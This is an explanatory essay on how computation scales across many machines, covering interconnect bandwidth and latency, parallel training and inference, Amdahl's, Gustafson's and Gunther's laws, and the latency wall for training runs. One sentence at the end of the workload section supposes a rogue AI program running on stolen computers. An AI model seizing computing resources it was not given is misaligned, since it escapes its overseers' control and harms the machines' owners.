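# How far computation scales across many machines, and what limits distributed AI

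## What it means for computation to scale, and how a data centre is built

Distributed computing uses many machines to work on one problem. A program running on a thousand times more computers might not do a thousand times more work, because machines that share a problem usually have to exchange data, and a machine does no useful work while it waits for data.

A small office job can illustrate the terms. One clerk has 1,200 letters to fold, put in envelopes and address from a list. Her *throughput*, the useful work completed per unit of time, is 120 letters an hour, so the job takes ten hours. Ten clerks take an hour and a quarter rather than the ideal one hour, because they share a single address list and get in each other's way. Their *speed-up*, the time one worker needs divided by the time the group needs, is 8. Their *parallel efficiency*, the speed-up divided by the number of workers,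 is 80%. Linear scaling means an efficiency of 100%.

Now suppose the list hangs in a room down the corridor. The walk takes a minute whether you check one postcode or fifty. That fixed delay, which applies to even the smallest request, is *latency*. *Bandwidth* is the amount of information that can be carried down the corridor per hour, so using a bigger trolley increases bandwidth without reducing latency.

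*Strong scaling* means adding workers to a job of fixed size, such as putting ten clerks on the same 1,200 letters. In *weak scaling*, the job grows in proportion to the number of workers, so the ten clerks get 12,000 letters. Weak scaling usually looks better because each clerk has as much folding to do between trips down the corridor as the lone clerk had. Under strong scaling, any part of the job that only one person can do at a time eventually limits the speedup, and Amdahl's law gives that limit.

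### The links that data crosses

In AI the workers are accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from NVIDIA; Google makes its own, called TPUs. Engineers measure an accelerator's speed in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it performs per second. NVIDIA's H100 is common enough that people often express computing capacity in "H100-equivalents".

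The first link, between a chip and its own memory, is already a bottleneck. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, compare the H100's peak of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision with the 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s) its memory can supply. The chip can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time one byte takes to arrive. To keep the chip busy, a program has to use each number it fetches many times, which in practice means multiplying matrices of roughly 900 by 900 or larger. Splitting a job across more chips shrinks these matrices, so efficiency can start to fall inside a single chip, before any data reaches a network.

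The next level is NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between nearby GPUs, which used to link the eight or so GPUs in one server and now links those in a whole rack. *Every Microsecond Matters* (2026) describes tests on such a rack, whose 72 GPUs share 130 TB/s of total bandwidth. The usual measure of delay at this level is the time taken by an *all-reduce*, an exchange that leaves every GPU with the sum of all the GPUs' numbers.

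The data-centre network connects the racks. It runs on either InfiniBand, a technology from supercomputing, or a version of Ethernet adapted to the same purpose. Both let a network card read and write another machine's memory directly, without going through that machine's operating system. NVIDIA estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre would hold 40,000 of its current Rubin GPUs, or more than 500 racks. A *node* is a self-contained machine or small group of machines within a larger network.

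Companies lay dedicated optical fibre between sites. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the delay at 5 microseconds per kilometre, plus about 28 microseconds for the switch at each site. A thousand kilometres of fibre adds 5 milliseconds. Hollow fibre, which high-frequency traders use, shortens the delay somewhat, but the delay still grows with distance. Bandwidth is easier to increase. One pair of fibres carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second each, and a company that needs more can lay more pairs.

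The last layer is the public internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed.

The table puts these links in one unit, gigabytes per second (GB/s), with eight bits to the byte.

| Link | What it joins | Bandwidth | Latency | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip memory | A GPU and its own data | 3,350 GB/s (H100); 19,200 GB/s (Rubin) | A few tenths of a microsecond per access | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph; NVIDIA |
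| NVLink | GPUs in one server or rack | 3,000 GB/s per GPU (Rubin) | About 10 microseconds for an all-reduce among 8 GPUs | NVIDIA; Erdil and Schneider-Joseph |
| InfiniBand or Ethernet | Racks in one data centre | 450 GB/s per GPU, both directions together (Rubin) | About 1 microsecond per message | NVIDIA; Erdil and Schneider-Joseph |
| Dedicated fibre | Data centres | 6,400 GB/s per fibre pair, each way | 5 microseconds per km, plus 28 per switch | Epoch AI |
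| Public internet | Homes and offices | 0.0075 GB/s upload from a home; 1.25 GB/s on a fast business line | About 100 milliseconds (business line) | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |

Bandwidth falls by a factor of about 2.5 million from the top row to the bottom, and latency rises by a factor of a few hundred thousand. Fibre is an exception because one pair has more bandwidth than a single GPU's NVLink connection, though a whole site has to share it.

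The bandwidths in the first three rows are the manufacturer's peak figures, and they can change. Early in 2026 NVIDIA announced 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth for Rubin, but it now lists 19.2 TB/s and 3 TB/s. The previous generation, Blackwell Ultra, had about 8 TB/s and 1.8 TB/s, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. A chip with better published figures does not run every program faster. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026), a research computing centre's test of its own workloads on two Blackwell chips, found that the nominally better chip was slower at a common kind of image processing.

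The figure of 10 microseconds for an all-reduce comes from a 2018 source and is for an eight-GPU server, so it gives only an order of magnitude. Newer hardware does not always have shorter memory delays. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) reports a delay of about 659 clock cycles on the H100 and about 877 on a newer consumer chip with a different type of memory.

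### How training uses many machines

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) follows this process in GPT-2, a small model with about 128 million parameters. Software first cuts the training text into tokens, fragments of about four characters. In the *forward pass*, the model predicts each next token. The *backward pass* runs the computation in reverse to calculate a gradient for every parameter, which measures how the error would change if that parameter changed. After the model has processed a set amount of text, called a *batch*, an optimiser uses the gradients to adjust all the parameters, which completes one training step. The next step starts from the adjusted parameters, so the steps have to happen one after another.

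A GPT-2 batch holds about half a million tokens, four times the length of Dante's *Divine Comedy*, and a GPT-3 batch holds 3.2 million. On a single NVIDIA L40S card, Avesani and colleagues processed about 105,000 tokens per second, so one step of 524,288 tokens takes 5 seconds. That is bearable for GPT-2, but they roughly estimate that training a model ten times larger on a trillion tokens would take one GPU more than three years.

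The simplest remedy is *data parallelism*. Each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, then an all-reduce sums the gradients so that every copy makes the same adjustment. With eight GPUs, each does 0.6 seconds of arithmetic per step. The gradients take up two bytes each, or 256 megabytes in total.

How long the exchange takes depends on how the GPUs carry it out. If each one sent its gradients to the seven others, it would send 1.8 gigabytes. In a *ring* all-reduce the GPUs instead pass chunks to their neighbours, adding as they go, and then pass the finished sums around a second time. Each GPU then sends only 448 megabytes, and that amount never exceeds twice the original data however large the ring grows. The number of rounds does grow: 14 for eight GPUs, 2,046 for 1,024. A *tree*, in which partial sums travel up to one GPU and the total travels back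 down, needs only about 20 rounds for 1,024 GPUs, but it concentrates traffic near the top. Engineers tend to choose trees for small messages and rings for big ones. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) gives a formula for the ring that separates the two kinds of cost:

time = start-up delay + (2(P − 1)/P) × (message size ÷ bandwidth)

where P is the number of GPUs. The start-up delay is latency, and it grows slowly with P.

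Applying the formula to the GPT-2 example shows how much the link matters. The transfer takes about 9 milliseconds over data-centre ports of 400 gigabits per second, so a step takes 0.63 seconds and eight GPUs train 7.9 times as fast as one. The same transfer takes a minute over home connections of 60 megabits per second, so eight GPUs would need twelve times as long per step as one GPU working alone. These figures leave out latency and assume that the exchange starts only when the arithmetic ends, but overlapping the two could save at most 0.6 seconds per step. For a much larger model like DeepSeek-v3, with 671 billion parameters, Epoch AI calculates that each exchange over home connections would take about 8 days and the whole training run 5,000 years.

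Even with good links, data parallelism can only speed up training so far. If the batch size is fixed, adding GPUs leaves each one with less arithmetic to do between exchanges, while the size of each exchange stays the same. A larger batch restores the balance, but beyond the critical batch size, more data per step brings sharply smaller gains.

A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, and training typically needs four to ten times that much. No single GPU has enough memory for this, so developers also split the model across several GPUs, which is called *model parallelism*.

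*Pipeline parallelism* divides a model's layers, the steps of computation it applies in sequence, into consecutive groups called stages, and gives each GPU one stage. Each GPU sends its intermediate results, or activations, to the GPU with the next stage. In the GPT-2 example, about 50 megabytes go forward and 50 back for each portion of the batch. This traffic is modest, but GPUs sit idle because later stages must wait for earlier ones to finish. With eight stages and an undivided batch, each GPU is idle seven-eighths of the time. Cutting the batch into m smaller pieces that pass through an N-stage pipeline one after another reduces the idle share to (N − 1)/(N − 1 + m), or 18% for eight stages and 32 pieces. More recent schedules can remove nearly all the idle time by moving some of the backward pass into the gaps, but they use more memory.

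*Tensor parallelism* splits the matrix multiplications inside each layer across GPUs. Each GPU computes only a partial result, so training requires two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. In the GPT-2 example, that means a 50-megabyte all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass. Few links outside a server or rack are fast enough for this, so engineers usually keep tensor parallelism on NVLink and run pipeline and data parallelism over the data-centre network. Large runs combine all three. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few specialised parts of the model, add a further exchange to route the tokens.

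The standard measure of overall efficiency is *model FLOP utilisation* (MFU), the share of the hardware's peak arithmetic rate that goes into useful model computation. Epoch AI has recorded values between 17% and 55% for notable training runs, with an estimate of about 34% for GPT-4. MFU is easy to confuse with parallel efficiency, which compares a cluster with one of its own machines rather than with the hardware's rated peak. Since one GPU already falls well short of its peak, a cluster can scale almost perfectly and still have an MFU of 40%.

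### How a model produces text

Running a trained model, or *inference*, needs no gradients or backward pass. The model processes the user's prompt at once, then produces its answer one token at a time, each depending on the tokens before it. *A3C3* (2026) explains that for every new token the chip has to move the model's weights (another name for its parameters) from memory to its arithmetic units. Memory bandwidth therefore usually limits the speed. The earlier 200-gigabyte model fits into the 288 gigabytes of a Rubin GPU, and at 19.2 TB/s one pass over the weights takes a little over 10 milliseconds. A single user can therefore get at most about 96 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic. Serving many users at once lets them share each pass, which raises total throughput but doesn't speed up any individual answer.

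An operator with more GPUs can run more copies of the model, and the copies don't need to exchange data. To speed up a single answer, or to run a model too big for one GPU, the operator has to split the model across several GPUs. With tensor parallelism, each token then requires two all-reduces per layer. A model with 96 layers, like GPT-3, needs 192 all-reduces per token, which add about 2 milliseconds if each takes 10 microseconds.

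These messages are tiny compared with gradients. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) puts them at 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. At NVLink speeds, 128 kilobytes take well under a microsecond to transmit, so almost all the time goes to the start-up delay. In training, by contrast, a single matrix multiplication typically lasts 1 to 10 milliseconds, so a few microseconds of delay make little difference. Some ways of splitting a layer need four all-reduces in sequence, while others need two. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) rates the saving as minor for training and significant for inference. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) points out that inference usually ran on one chip before language models. Engineers designed today's fast interconnects for training, with bandwidth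 as the priority.

*Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) found that communication between GPUs could take up 30–40% of the time spent producing tokens under tensor parallelism. Software accounts for part of the communication time. In the multi-node study, NVIDIA's standard communication library was faster than a rival within a node, but across nodes it took 1.5 to 2 times as long for messages of 512 kilobytes to 1 megabyte.

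Pipeline parallelism puts much less load on the network. Eight stages need seven transfers per pass, and *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) reports that these have little effect on response time. A pipeline makes room for a bigger model and raises total throughput, but it doesn't make a single answer arrive faster, because each token still has to go through every stage in turn.

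### Three kinds of workload

How well a program scales therefore depends on which of three kinds of work it is doing.

*Independent jobs* exchange nothing while they run, as when many copies of a model answer unrelated questions. A thousand times more machines can do nearly a thousand times more work, provided there are enough questions, but no single question is answered sooner. Network speed hardly matters for these jobs. At four bytes per token, the 96 tokens per second from the GPU above are about 400 bytes per second, so one home upload line could in principle carry the output of nearly 20,000 such GPUs.

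*One tightly coupled job* requires its machines to exchange data at every step or every layer. Examples include ordinary training and running one model across several machines with tensor parallelism. All the machines advance together, so a few slow ones can hold up the rest, and the worst link tends to set the speed. The GPT-2 calculation is an example of such a job on a network unsuited to it.

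*Many copies that communicate occasionally* lie in between. In low-communication training, of which DiLoCo is the best-known method, each copy of a model trains alone for many steps before the copies combine their changes. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's developers went up to 500 steps between exchanges, which cut bandwidth 500-fold with only a small loss in performance, although the loss grows with the number of copies. AI agents that work on parts of a shared project and message each other follow a similar pattern. The network is less of an obstacle for work like this, but the separate efforts lose some of their value when they are combined. What a rogue AI program could do with many stolen computers is disputed, and the answer depends a good deal on which of these workloads it would be running.

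## The mathematical laws of parallel speed-up

Most jobs include some work that only one machine can do at a time, such as starting the program or combining the final results. Suppose a job takes one machine 100 hours, and one of those hours is work that cannot be shared. A thousand machines can finish the other 99 hours of work in six minutes, so the whole job takes an hour and six minutes, a speed-up of 91. With 10,000 machines the shared part takes 36 seconds and the speed-up is 99, so the 9,000 extra machines save about five minutes.

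### Amdahl's law

The general formula follows from the same reasoning. If one machine needs time T, and a share s of that time is serial, then N machines need sT for the serial part and (1 − s)T/N for the rest. Dividing T by the sum of the two gives the speed-up:

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/s. With a serial share of 1%, the speed-up never exceeds 100. With a thousand machines, even a serial share of 0.1% halves the speed-up, from 1,000 to about 500.

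The formula is named after Gene Amdahl, an engineer at IBM, but *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) points out that it came later than his original paper. That paper, *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), made the case in words and percentages. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were "housekeeping", which organised data for the main calculation, and this work seemed to be sequential. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share, but that cutting it to a third was highly improbable. A sequential share of 20% limits the speed-up to 5 times, and a share of 13% limits it to 7.5 times, which fits his estimate of five to seven times. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing gets faster at nearly the same rate.

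The serial work is often spread through a job as a chain of tasks that each need the result of the one before. Wenzel's lecture slides, *Performance Metrics* (2020), give an example with 18 equal tasks, where the longest chain is nine tasks long. However many processors are used, this job takes at least as long as nine tasks, so the speed-up can't exceed 2. The steps of a training run also form a chain like this.

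### Gustafson's reply

Two decades later, a team at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States seemed to have exceeded the limit. They ran three simulations, of stress in a beam, surface waves and an unstable fluid, on a computer with 1,024 processors. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), Gustafson reported speed-ups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 for programs with serial shares of 0.4% to 0.8%. Amdahl's formula gives only 110 to 200 for those shares. According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), major newspapers ran stories suggesting that someone had disproved a basic law of computing.

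In fact Gustafson had measured something different. He observed that people who get a bigger computer rarely use it to run the same problem faster. They run a bigger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps, and wait about as long as before. So he held the running time constant and let the problem grow. Suppose a thousand machines run for one hour and spend 1% of it on serial work. One machine would need the same 0.01 hours for the serial part, but 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 hours for the rest. The speed-up is about 990:

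S = s + (1 − s)N

Both formulas are correct, because "1%" refers to different things in each. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that Gustafson defined the serial share by the running time on the parallel machine, whereas Amdahl's formula uses the running time on a single processor. In the example, one machine would spend 36 seconds of its 990 hours on serial work, or about 0.001%. Putting that share into Amdahl's formula also gives a speed-up of 990.

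Amdahl's formula is more useful when the size of the job is fixed, and Gustafson's when people want to use more machines to do a bigger job. A weather forecaster with more machines can use a finer grid, but a person waiting for a chatbot's answer has a job of fixed size. Gustafson overstated his case when he wrote that nobody runs a fixed-size problem on varying numbers of processors except in academic research. His formula also assumes that serial time stays the same as the problem grows, which he had found to be true only as a first approximation. The one-machine time in the formula is hypothetical, as his diagram shows. In AI training, a bigger job usually means a bigger batch, and the critical batch size limits how far the batch can usefully grow.

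### Contention and consistency

Under both formulas, an extra machine never does any harm. Real systems sometimes get slower as they grow, and Neil Gunther, a specialist in computer performance, extended Amdahl's law in 1993 to allow for this. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, gives the result, which he calls the Universal Scalability Law:

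C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

C(N) is the throughput of N machines divided by the throughput of one.

The constant a stands for contention, the time that machines lose waiting for something they share. Amdahl had described a case of it in 1967, when he estimated that two processors sharing a memory would perform only 1.8 times as well as one, because they would sometimes need the same part of the memory at the same moment.

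The constant b represents the overhead of keeping the machines' data consistent. If every machine holds a copy of the same data and any machine can change it, each one may have to check with all the others. Ten machines form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Searching a fixed body of text involves neither kind of overhead, but an online booking system involves both because every sale changes the number of seats left.

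It is easier to see what the constants do in terms of time. If one machine takes time T, then N machines take:

T/N + aT(N − 1)/N + bT(N − 1)

The first term shrinks as the number of machines grows. The second levels off at aT, which is the serial part in Amdahl's law. Setting b to zero gives Amdahl's formula, with a in place of s. The third term keeps growing, so at some point another machine adds more time than it saves. Throughput peaks at N = √((1 − a)/b) and then falls. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.000001, throughput peaks at about 995 machines, which do 83 times the work of one.

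The table compares the three formulas, with a serial share of 1% for the first two and these values of a and b for the third.

| Machines | Amdahl | Gustafson | Universal Scalability Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 990 | 83 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 9,900 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 99.9 | 99,000 | 9 |

A million machines would do slightly less work than one. But Amdahl's law and the Universal Scalability Law give almost the same speed-ups for up to 100 machines, so a test at that scale would show little sign of this decline.

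Gunther derives his law from queueing theory, and the derivation shows that it describes a bad case, in which all the machines need the shared resource at once. If a hundred machines each needed the resource 1% of the time, but took turns using it and kept working in the meantime, they could in principle reach a speed-up of 100 instead of 50. Adding more machines would still not raise the speed-up above 100. Ordinary training fits the bad case, since all the GPUs reach the all-reduce together.

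Some systems scale faster than linearly for a while. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025) notes that the law can describe this if a is negative. *Performance Ponderings*, Gunther's annotated list of his work, describes such results for Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets on clusters. He and his colleagues found a hidden overhead that later made the scaling worse.

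### Waiting for the slowest machine

The three formulas treat all machines as equally fast at all times. In practice a machine may slow down because another program is using its disk, or to avoid overheating. *The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) calculates how such slowdowns affect a service that needs answers from many servers at once. Suppose each server normally answers in 10 milliseconds but takes a second or more 1% of the time. If a request needs 100 servers, the chance that none of them is slow is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The other 63% of requests take a second or more. If a request needs 2,000 servers and each is slow once in 10,000 answers, almost one request in five is delayed.

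Measurements from a real Google service show the same effect. A request to a single random server finished within 10 milliseconds 99% of the time. For the same share of requests, all the servers answered within 140 milliseconds, and 95% of them answered within 70. Waiting for the last 5% therefore accounted for half of the delay.

The 63% figure assumes that servers slow down independently. If they all slowed down at the same moments, only 1% of requests would be slow. For this reason, Dean and Barroso suggest sometimes scheduling background work on all machines at the same time. Operators can also send a second copy of a request to a different server when the first is late. In one Google test that read 1,000 values from 100 servers, 99.9% of the reads finished within 74 milliseconds with this method, compared with 1,800 without it, and it added only 2% more requests. A search engine can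 leave out the slowest servers and return slightly incomplete results.

Ordinary training can't leave machines out so easily, because the all-reduce needs gradients from every GPU. If each of 100 GPUs takes twice as long as usual on 1% of its steps, 63% of all steps take twice as long and efficiency falls to about 61%. With 1,000 GPUs almost every step is slow, so efficiency falls to 50%. Adding more GPUs wouldn't lower it further unless the larger cluster also had rarer, longer delays.

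### Fitting Amdahl's law to eight GPUs

To predict anything with these formulas, an engineer needs the constants for a particular job. One approach is to time the job on N machines and solve Amdahl's formula for s:

s = (1/S − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

Karp and Flatt, in *Measuring parallel processor performance* (1990), proposed this as a way to judge parallel programs.

In *Scalability Analysis of Distributed Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Training on High-Performance Computing Systems*, Chen, García-Selfa and Quesada Barriuso (2026) trained a type of neural network that learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Training took 901 seconds on one GPU and 151 seconds on eight, a speed-up of 5.97. From this they inferred a serial share of about 4.9%, which implies a maximum speed-up of about 20, however many GPUs are used.

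The same calculation gives very different ceilings for their smaller runs. Two GPUs on one node were 1.60 times as fast as one, which implies a serial share of 25% and a ceiling of 4. Four GPUs on two nodes were 3.11 times as fast as one, which implies a share of 9.6% and a ceiling of about 10. Eight GPUs easily beat the ceiling calculated from two. A true serial share would stay the same as GPUs were added, so something else must account for much of the loss.

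The likely cause is a fixed loss on each GPU. Chen and colleagues also ran a weak-scaling test, in which each GPU always had 25,000 samples to process. Throughput per GPU fell by 21% from one GPU to two, then barely changed up to eight. The researchers attribute this drop to the overhead of distributed training. If each GPU loses a fifth of its speed on joining a group, the speed-up has no upper limit, but solving Amdahl's formula for s gives a serial share that appears to shrink with every GPU added.

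These explanations give very different forecasts. For 64 GPUs, a serial share of 4.9% predicts a speed-up of 16, while constant efficiency at the eight-GPU level of 75% predicts 48. The actual speed-up may lie in between, since efficiency fell from 80% on two GPUs to 75% on eight. A fit that excludes the one-GPU run and models the run time as a fixed part plus a part inversely proportional to N gives a fixed part of about 12 seconds and a maximum speed-up near 75.

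Measurements on eight GPUs therefore don't justify a speed-up ceiling of 20. The evidence is also limited because Chen and colleagues ran each setup only once, and their largest network had only 21,542 parameters and learned a simple mathematical function. They describe the 4.9% as a summary of all the overheads that don't shrink with more GPUs, rather than as a literal share of the code.

Amdahl's formula has one unknown, the serial share, so it will fit any single measurement of a speed-up between 1 and N, and such a fit is no evidence that the formula is right. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) makes the same objection to fitting a similar formula with two unknowns to one observation. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing small teams of AI agents on tasks designed to have a known serial share.

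A wider range of measurements helps, but extrapolation is still risky. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) reports training throughput of 1,024 samples per second on 4 nodes, 1,980 on 8, 3,600 on 16, 5,800 on 32 and 8,200 on 64. With the 4-node result as the baseline, the inferred serial share rises from 3.4% at 8 nodes to 6.7% at 64, whereas it fell in the eight-GPU study. A rising share suggests overhead that grows with the number of machines, which the constant b represents.

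Amdahl's law, with a serial share calculated from the 32-node result, predicts about 8,700 samples per second on 64 nodes, which is 6% too high. The Universal Scalability Law, fitted to all the results up to 32 nodes, predicts about 6,900, which is 16% too low, and a peak at around 63 nodes. Measured throughput rose 41% between 32 and 64 nodes.

### Where the constants come from

Gunther calls his law universal because the formula is the same for every type of computer and network, and only the values of a and b differ. The formulas therefore show what kinds of curve to expect, such as one that levels off or one that peaks and falls, but not the number of machines at which either happens. They also rely on simplifications. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out that Amdahl's formula assumes identical processors and a fixed division between serial and parallel work. The first assumption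 is false for a collection of assorted computers in homes and offices.

For a simple enough job, such as the GPT-2 example in the previous section, we can calculate the constants from the hardware. The transfer time and start-up delay of that example's ring all-reduce have exactly the form of the second and third terms in Gunther's expression for time. Over its data-centre ports, with a delay of 1 microsecond per round, a is about 0.002 and b is about 0.0000004.

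Training would then be fastest with about 1,600 GPUs, at about 300 times the speed of one. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that a GPU processes a small part of the batch as efficiently as the whole batch. It also depends heavily on latency. If each round took 10 microseconds instead of one, training would be fastest with about 500 GPUs, at only 165 times the speed of a single GPU.

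## A theoretical limit on the size of a training run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated where training stops scaling, because finding the limit by experiment would need millions of GPUs. Their simulator searches for the best way to divide a three-month training run among any number of GPUs. With the hardware and methods of 2024, GPUs spend a growing share of their time waiting for data once a run exceeds about 10^28 FLOP in total. Beyond about 10^31 FLOP, no number of GPUs could finish the run in three months. Both estimates depend heavily on how much text a model can usefully process in one training step, which several groups have since measured.

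### Why larger runs leave each GPU less to do

Training contains two long sequences of operations in which each operation depends on the result of the previous one. The first goes through the layers of the model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simplify a language model to a stack of layers with two matrix multiplications each, because matrix multiplications make up most of the arithmetic in a real model. A model with 100 layers then requires 200 multiplications in a row for the forward pass and 200 more for the backward pass.

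The second sequence is the training steps, whose number is the amount of training text divided by the batch size. The calculation follows the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding that a model makes the best use of a given amount of arithmetic when it trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would train on 20 trillion tokens. With a batch of four million tokens, about the size used to train the 2023 model Falcon-180B, training takes five million steps.

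Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so at 20 tokens per parameter the total is 120 times the square of the number of parameters. A model ten times larger needs a hundred times the arithmetic, and a hundred times as many GPUs to finish in the same three months. If the batch stays the same, it also takes ten times as many steps. Each step then has ten times as much arithmetic, shared among a hundred times as many GPUs, so each GPU does a tenth as much per step.

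### How finely GPUs can divide the work

A GPU becomes inefficient when its share of the work gets too small, because smaller matrix multiplications have lower *arithmetic intensity*, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves. At 8-bit precision, an H100 needs about 299 multiply-and-add operations per byte to stay busy. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ of these operations, and the chip moves 3n² bytes because it reads two matrices and writes one. The arithmetic intensity is therefore n/3, which reaches 299 when n is about 896.

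Suppose eight GPUs share a multiplication of this size. If they halve it along each of its three dimensions, each GPU multiplies matrices of 448 by 448, does 149 operations per byte and runs at half speed. Together they are four times as fast as one GPU. If they instead cut the job into eight slices along one dimension, each GPU runs at 30% of full speed and the group is 2.4 times as fast as one.

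The traffic between GPUs follows the same geometry. The multiplication can be represented as a cube whose volume is the arithmetic and whose surface area is the data. Cutting the cube into eight smaller cubes leaves the total volume unchanged but doubles the total surface area, and cutting it into N cubes multiplies the surface area by the cube root of N. As N grows, each GPU's share of the arithmetic shrinks faster than its share of the data, so it must move more data for every operation. In training, two of the cube's dimensions are the widths of a layer, which tensor parallelism divides, and the third is the batch, which data parallelism divides.

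Pipeline parallelism also requires splitting the batch, because GPUs sit idle unless there are many more pieces than stages. By the earlier formula for idle time, 100 stages and 100 pieces leave every GPU idle half the time, and reducing this to 10% takes 891 pieces. Even a schedule with no idle time needs at least 199 pieces. Split 199 ways, a batch of four million tokens gives pieces of about 20,000 tokens, which data parallelism has to divide again among the copies of the model.

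These requirements together limit how many GPUs can work efficiently. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, a server with eight H100s using 16-bit numbers must process about 600 tokens at a time to avoid being slowed by its memory. It must also hold a square block of weights about 26,400 numbers on a side to avoid being slowed by the network. For a model with 13 trillion parameters in 100 layers, the batch is large enough for about 34 copies of the model, each copy has 100 stages, and each stage can be spread over about 93 servers. The total is about 316,000 servers, or 2.5 million GPUs, which at full speed would perform 2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months.

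### Too little bandwidth or too much delay

A developer can add GPUs beyond this point, but the benefit depends on what limits the run. If the limit is bandwidth, new GPUs help because they come with their own memory and network connections. Utilisation falls roughly as N^(−1/3) when developers divide the work along the three dimensions of the cube, and as N^(−1/4) when they also divide it by layer. Ten times as many GPUs therefore do between 4.6 and 5.6 times as much work in the same time, and a hundred times as many do between 22 and 32 times as much. A developer with enough money can keep adding GPUs, though this is wasteful.

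When latency is the bottleneck, utilisation falls as 1/N and extra GPUs add nothing. The two sequences of operations are then the serial part of the job in Amdahl's law, and their total delay sets a minimum training time:

minimum time = (D/b) × 4L × t

Here D is the number of training tokens and b is the batch size, so D/b is the number of steps. L is the number of layers, each of which requires four multiplications in sequence, and t is the shortest possible time for one multiplication and the exchange that follows it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that an A100, the predecessor of the H100, takes about 4.5 microseconds for even a very small multiplication, and they set t at 9 microseconds because network delays are also on the order of microseconds.

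The table applies the formula to models with 100 layers and a batch of four million tokens. Each step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

| Parameters | Training compute | Steps | Minimum training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 million | 5 hours |
| 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP | 50 million | 2 days |
| 100 trillion | 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP | 500 million | 3 weeks |
| 440 trillion | 2.3 × 10^31 FLOP | 2.2 billion | 3 months |

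The last row is the "latency wall". Latency starts to waste GPU time in smaller runs, at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, because a pipeline schedule that keeps every GPU busy takes three times as long per step as the fastest possible schedule. With that schedule, the largest model that can finish training in time is a third of the size and needs a ninth of the arithmetic.

These delays hardly mattered for the models of 2024. When Falcon-180B's developers trained it on 4,096 GPUs, a typical multiplication took over 200 times as long as the 4.5-microsecond minimum.

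### How far away the limits are

The full simulator gives results similar to those from these formulas. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that efficient scaling ends when utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. This happens at 2 × 10^28 FLOP for H100s and 3 × 10^28 for A100s. The H100 is newer but has the lower limit because its arithmetic speed improved more than its memory and network bandwidth. Their abstract rounds the H100 figure to 10^28, while Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, gives 2 × 10^28. For mixture-of-experts models the H100 limit is 7 × 10^28, assuming these models can use larger batches.

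When the summary appeared in 2024, the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the biggest runs were growing four- to fivefold each year. Projecting that growth forward gives around 10^27 FLOP for today's largest run, in late 2026, which is about a twentieth of the H100 limit and a 20,000th of the latency wall. The same trend would reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, about four years after the summary, although Epoch AI wrote that it would take around three.

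Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that their formulas are accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. They also left out hardware failures and assumed that every GPU always runs at the same speed, and both simplifications make the limits look further away than they are. The latency wall depends on the squares of the batch size, the number of layers and the delay, so a threefold error in any of them changes the result ninefold.

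### How large a batch can usefully be

If everything else stays the same, doubling the batch size quadruples both limits. A developer can always make the batch bigger, but the benefit gets smaller. A gradient computed from a batch is an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll, and once the estimate is good enough a larger sample changes little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2018 for how much one step reduces the model's error, or *loss*:

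loss reduction = largest possible reduction / (1 + b_noise/b)

The noise scale, b_noise, measures how much the gradients from different pieces of text differ. A batch a tenth as large as the noise scale achieves 9% of the largest possible reduction in loss per step, a batch equal to it achieves 50%, and a batch ten times as large achieves 91%. The first tenfold increase in batch size therefore makes each step 5.5 times as effective, but the second only 1.8 times. In this formula, the noise scale is also the critical batch size.

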